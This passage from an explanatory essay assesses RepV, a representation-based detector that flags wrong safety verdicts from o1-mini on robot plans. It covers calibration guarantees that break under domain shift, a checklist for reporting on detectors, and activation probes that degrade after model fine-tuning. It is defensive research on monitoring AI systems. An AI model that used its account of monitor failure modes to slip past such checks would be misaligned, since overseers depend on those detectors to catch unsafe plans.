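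The guarantee also assumes that new plans come from the same distribution as the calibration plans, all of which were for driving. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report guarantees above 90 percent for a plan they ran on the indoor robot and above 95 percent for one they ran on the drone. In the invented example, a quarter of the calibration plans had the other label. If half of the plans in a new domain had it, and the distances within each group stayed the same, there would be 24 errors for every 212 correct plans. The correct average would fall from 96.4 to 89.8 percent, but RepV's guarantee would stay at 96.4 percent until someone collected new calibration data.

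Researchers can test such guarantees by grouping new plans by their stated probability and counting how many verdicts in each group are correct. Among plans with guarantees around 95 percent, about 95 percent of the verdicts should be correct. RepV's four test settings together provide 800 verdicts to compare with the model checker's answers, enough for a rough version of this test, but the paper doesn't report one.

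### What a report on a detector should contain

Gao argues that a claim about an alarm is meaningful only if it specifies eight things, including what the alarm predicts, the unit for counting alarms, the calibration data and the downsides of intervening. The table adapts this idea to projections and applies it to RepV.

| What a report should contain | RepV |
|---|---|
| What an alarm predicts, and when it comes | That o1-mini's verdict on a finished plan is wrong, before the robot carries out the plan |
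| What counts as one case | One plan checked against one rule |
| How common unsafe cases are in use | Missing |
| Detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance, for each kind of input | Only overall accuracy, for each of four settings |
| The results of a simpler detector with the same inputs | Missing |
| The calibration data, and how often verdicts with a given probability were right | 400 driving plans, with no check of the probabilities |
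| What follows an alarm, and what a check costs | RepV reverses the verdict; a check takes about 2.5 seconds |

The third and fourth rows matter most to a potential user. With the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of cases that are unsafe, anyone can work out what fraction of alarms will be correct. If the developers don't know how common unsafe cases will be, they can give results for several plausible rates, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

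### When fast retraining helps

RepV needs retraining for fields such as medicine or finance. Yang and colleagues consider this practical because training and calibration together take less than 0.4 seconds, but they acknowledge that collecting the labeled data both steps need is the main difficulty. For 800 new plans, o1-mini would take up to 40 minutes at 3 seconds each, and experts would have to write each rule as a logical formula before the model checker could supply the correct answers.

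Fast retraining is useful when the model that produces the vectors changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two language models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Storing the models' weights with fewer bits rarely affected the probes' performance much, but fine-tuning lowered their AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of tests, depending on the method.

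Across all updates, probes for harmful prompts lost a median of 2.4 points of AUC but 10 points of detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, so AUC again understated the problem. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the vectors but in a different direction. In a targeted test, Duan repaired all 111 outdated probes by realigning the new vectors, without new labels.

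A few labeled examples from the setting where a detector will be used can also improve it. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with 32 examples from each new dataset, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model.

The need to retrain is more worrying if only the subject has changed, not the model or the encoder, because the old projection may have relied on the vocabulary of its training domain. If so, retraining may just replace that vocabulary with the new domain's, and the detector can fail again on the next subject. Because retraining is quick, developers may also be tempted to refit after every failure and never find out how well the detector works on inputs it wasn't fitted to.

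RepV can cause such a change itself, because fine-tuning the planner on plans with high guarantees changes the plans it writes. The old calibration data then no longer represent the planner's output, so Yang and colleagues would need fresh calibration plans from the new planner before relying on the guarantees again.

Before retraining for a new domain, developers should test the old projection on the first labelled examples from that domain. If the projection still ranks them well, a new threshold and new calibration data may be enough. If it does little better than chance, they should find out what it was relying on before they train a replacement.
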